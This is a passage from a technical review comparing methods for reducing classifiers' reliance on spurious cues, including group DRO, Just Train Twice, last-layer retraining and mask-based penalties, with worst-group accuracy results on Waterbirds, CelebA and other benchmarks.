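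$$\frac1g\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac1{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\big|$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent expects from action $a$ in state $s$, $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, and $f_i(s)$ is a blurred version of the screen. EXPAND also applies the trainer's good and bad labels to the blurred screens.

With a simulated trainer, EXPAND needed about 35% less experience than learning from labels alone on the taxi game and Pong, but it had no advantage on Montezuma's Revenge. Blurring the whole screen did not help, so the gain depended on the boxes. EXPAND requires the agent's outputs to stay stable. Penalizing mismatches between the boxes and the agent's attention map, which serves as an explanation of its behavior, failed on all five games. Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the map to the boxes conflicted with earning reward.

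Human trainers also gave useful feedback on a driving game. In at most 30 minutes, they provided an average of 2,026 labels with boxes or 2,405 without them, and the agents trained with boxes learned considerably faster. None of the games contained a planted cue that changed at test time, so the experiments did not test whether boxes reduce reliance on irrelevant objects.

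## Methods that need no feature annotations

A mask marks which features to ignore. The main alternatives rely on exceptions, which are training examples where an irrelevant feature points to the wrong answer. How well these methods work depends largely on how many exceptions there are.

### Fifty exceptions, or none

If a training set has 1,000 images in two equal classes, and a cue indicates the wrong class in 25 images of each, a model that uses only the cue scores 95% on average and 0% in the worst group.

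Counting each exception 19 times gives each of the four combinations of label and cue a weight of 475. The cue-only model then gets only half of the total weight right, while a model that uses the core feature gets all of it right, so training now strongly favours the latter.

If the cue agrees with the label in all 1,000 images, reweighting can't favor the core feature over the cue. As with Decoy MNIST, a model that uses the cue and one that uses the core feature can have the same loss on every image, so their total losses are equal under any weighting. Something besides the labelled images has to indicate that the cue is irrelevant, such as a mask, a balanced set of images from elsewhere, or an assumption built into the model.

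Real data is less clear-cut. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives worst-group accuracy on two versions of Waterbirds for methods that use no cue labels in training:

| | Background agrees in 95% | Background agrees in 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Training on the examples with the highest loss | 73.1% | 58.0% |
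| Learning from Failure | 79.1% | 61.5% |

Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased model does poorly on. It still helped when the background matched the bird type in 100% of training images, though its accuracy of 61.5% was not far above guessing. It probably helped because some backgrounds are hard to recognize. A waterbird on a muddy bank, for example, is a weak exception to the pattern even if its background is labeled as water.

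### A cue label for every example

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) needs to know the value of the cue in every training example, such as "water" or "land". Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use these cue labels to form groups and minimize the average loss of whichever group is worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

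Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it, and compute the loss.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Update the model on that example, with the size of the update multiplied by $q_g$.

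Suppose the four groups start with equal weights, the two large groups have a loss of 0.05, the two small ones have a loss of 3, and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the losses stayed the same for 100 updates per group, each small group would have 47.5% of the weight and each large one 2.5%, the reverse of their shares of the 1,000 images. In practice, the small groups' losses fall as their weights rise. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

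A large network can defeat it by memorizing the exceptions. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. Once the network has memorized those 56, every group's training loss is near zero and the weights hardly matter. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. These are their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

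| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Without the extra regularization, group DRO brought no improvement on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where both methods scored 41.1%, but it did improve the Waterbirds result, contrary to what they write. Because small groups are easiest to memorize, they also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With strong weight decay, this raised the Waterbirds result from 84.6% to 90.5%.

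Fixed weights, which make each group count equally, are simpler than group DRO and did nearly as well on photographs. After a wider search for good settings, they gave 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. But on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, they gave 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

Group labels also don't capture variation within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell when the mix of species in the minority group changed at test time.

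### Using the first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice finds likely exceptions without cue labels on the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a model normally for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model in which each of those examples counts several times.
4. Try different settings, and keep the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with cue labels.

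In the 1,000-image example, a first model that used only the cue would get exactly the 50 exceptions wrong. On Waterbirds, the first model's mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those birds made up only 19.1% of the mistakes. The model also got many waterbirds on water wrong, because waterbirds are the rarer class. Some of the benefit came from giving these waterbirds on water extra weight. When the researchers stopped doing so, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

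The method's weak point is that it needs cue labels to choose good settings. When settings were chosen by average validation accuracy, which requires no cue labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, below the 72.6% that ordinary training reached with settings chosen using cue labels. However, a validation set of 119 labelled images was enough to reach 86.9%.

Wrong labels cause another problem. If an annotator mislabelled 20 of the 1,000 images at random, about 19 would count as mistakes and get extra weight. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) is an attempt to handle spurious cues and wrong labels together.

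### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on the background has failed to learn about the bird. They trained networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on three versions of Waterbirds and tested them with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones:

| Background agrees with the label in training | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
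|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without exceptions recognized birds well when there was no background to mislead it. It had the right features but gave too much weight to the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network normally.
2. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, preferably ones the network hasn't trained on.
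3. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and fit a new last layer on the balanced set.

Suppose the frozen layers output a bird feature and a background feature, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the old last layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model misclassifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background does not help predict the label, so training the new layer on that set should give the background little or no weight.

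Kirichenko and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. These include CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the cue is gender; MultiNLI, where the task is to say how two sentences are related and words like "never" are a cue for contradiction; and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women.

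| Method | Cue labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO with far fewer cue labels. It uses the validation set both to train and to choose settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should do the same.

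The method can only reweight features that the network has already learned. One experiment trained networks from scratch on images with a simple handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the label, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well. In a separate test, an ImageNet network classified by shape rather than texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this only to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on them gave 81.4%.

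### Inferring the groups, or doing without them

Some methods try to find the groups automatically. One approach clusters the network's internal representations. Spectral relevance analysis instead computes a heatmap for each image and clusters the heatmaps, much as Schramowski and colleagues did with the plant images. A person then inspects a few clusters, rather than labelling every image, and decides which ones show reliance on a cue.

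Delzer and Bender tried this on nine small datasets with strong cues and could not get usable labels for four of them. The method failed on both versions of a task where the cue was a person's gender, which has no single visible sign. On some other datasets, finding good clusters took so much tuning that they doubt anyone who didn't already know the cue could have found them.

Researchers still compare these methods largely by their use of cue labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) groups its competitors by whether they use cue labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. *SAGE* (2026), which generates extra training images, claims to need no labels or hand-picked validation set, and notes that methods like Just Train Twice still depend on a validation set balanced by hand.

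*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses neither cue labels nor masks. It penalizes the input gradient of $\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$, where $f_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, on the idea that good features contribute steadily from one input to the next while bad ones fluctuate. That may be true of many bad features, but the penalty would miss a swatch that always contributes in the same way. Find-another-explanation and learned masks, described earlier, don't need annotations either, but neither can identify the relevant features by itself.

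### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

Results so far suggest that good features from pretraining on varied images aren't enough when the new training data is perfectly confounded, though they should help because the model has already seen birds in many settings. On a version of Waterbirds where every training background matches the bird type, DINOv2 did little better than guessing on the worst group until Fel and colleagues penalized its reliance on the background.

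*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a similar result for CLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained on images paired with text. After an extra round of pretraining to ignore backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was above 90%, even when every bird in the training set appeared on its usual background. When 95% did, the method slightly outperformed last-layer retraining with cue labels. It also beat a control trained on the same amount of data, so the benefit didn't come just from more images. The problem is therefore easier to fix in large models, but in both studies the researchers still had to specify that the background was irrelevant.

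### Direct comparisons with feature annotations

Heo and colleagues included group DRO in their tests of mask-based methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| | Decoy MNIST | Plants | ISIC skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Projected gradient descent and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

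They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to group DRO, because the other methods get a mask for every image that needs one. It may be even more unfair, because they define the groups by label alone on Decoy MNIST and the plants. If group DRO trained on those groups, it received no information about the cue, and its gain over ordinary training must have come from something else, such as regularization.

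ISIC is a fairer test because group DRO can give more weight to the non-cancerous lesions without a patch. Group DRO came within 1.7 points of the gradient penalty on the worst group, but its average over groups was 66.6%, compared with 76.4% for the penalty and 77.3% for ordinary training.

Delzer and Bender came closer to comparing methods that use the same annotations, though they tested a concept penalty rather than one based on masks. They gave the same cue labels to last-layer retraining, group DRO and the concept penalty of Dreyer and colleagues. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with 800 for training, and a cue that agreed with the label 98% of the time in at least one class. Each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

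Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses no labels for the irrelevant feature. A generator edits each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. This adds exceptions to the correlation between the irrelevant feature and the class, so the method can work even when the original data has none.

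In the table, the first two columns of results are averages over all nine datasets. The last two each cover one task. The first task is telling a bright square from a dark one, with background brightness as the cue, and the second is finding cancer in tissue samples, with each hospital's colouring as the cue.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group | Worst group: squares | Worst group: tissue |
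|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 50.3% | 53.9% |
| Concept penalty | 78.9% | 60.5% | 53.6% | 68.7% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% | 88.3% | 45.9% |

With equal cue labels, the concept penalty did better on average than either group method. But the setup put both group methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining usually had only 32 images to learn from, all of which the network had already trained on. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that was already biased. Counterfactual distillation had a major advantage because its teacher was trained on balanced data. The methods that used validation images to choose settings had only 2 per minority group, so finding good settings was partly luck.

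Neither study measured annotation time. A cue label is surely quicker than a mask, since it takes one click and a box takes two. But most cue labels don't find an exception. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction $r$ of the images, finding $n$ exceptions takes about $n/(1-r)$ labels. Twenty exceptions would take 400 labels at 95% agreement and 2,000 at 99%, and at 100% there would be none to find. Masks don't have this problem, because every masked image that contains the cue can be used. Masks should therefore become the better use of annotation time as exceptions get rarer, though nobody has established how rare they must be.

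### Choosing a method and combining methods

Annotators can't mark a cue in advance if nobody knows what it is. Just Train Twice and clustering can still find groups the model handles badly, if the data contains examples where the cue points to the wrong label. The user also needs a way to choose the settings, which is difficult without cue labels.

Cue labels are most useful when the cue is known but has no location, such as a photograph's colour cast or a patient's sex, which anyone can label but no mask could isolate. Group DRO or last-layer retraining is the simplest choice when many examples break the correlation between cue and class. When only a few do, the same labels may be better used to find a direction for a concept penalty, as in Delzer and Bender's tests. Finding the direction still requires at least one class with examples both with and without the cue, or pairs of images made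 for the purpose.

Masks have the clearest advantage when the cue occupies a specific part of the input and few or no training examples break its link to the label. Last-layer retraining can also work when the training data are perfectly confounded, provided a small balanced set is available from elsewhere, but a clinic that could collect such a set might not have the problem to begin with.

The approaches can also support one another. Mask-based methods need data without the cue's usual correlation to choose the penalty strength, and a small validation set with cue labels could provide that data. Looking through the first model's mistakes could help an annotator discover what to mark, which in the 1,000-image example means checking 50 images instead of all of them. Masks can also help create the exceptions that reweighting needs, as when Roder and Schweighofer paste birds onto new backgrounds.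 Kirichenko and colleagues suggest using masks to guide which features the last layer uses, which might remove the need for a balanced set.
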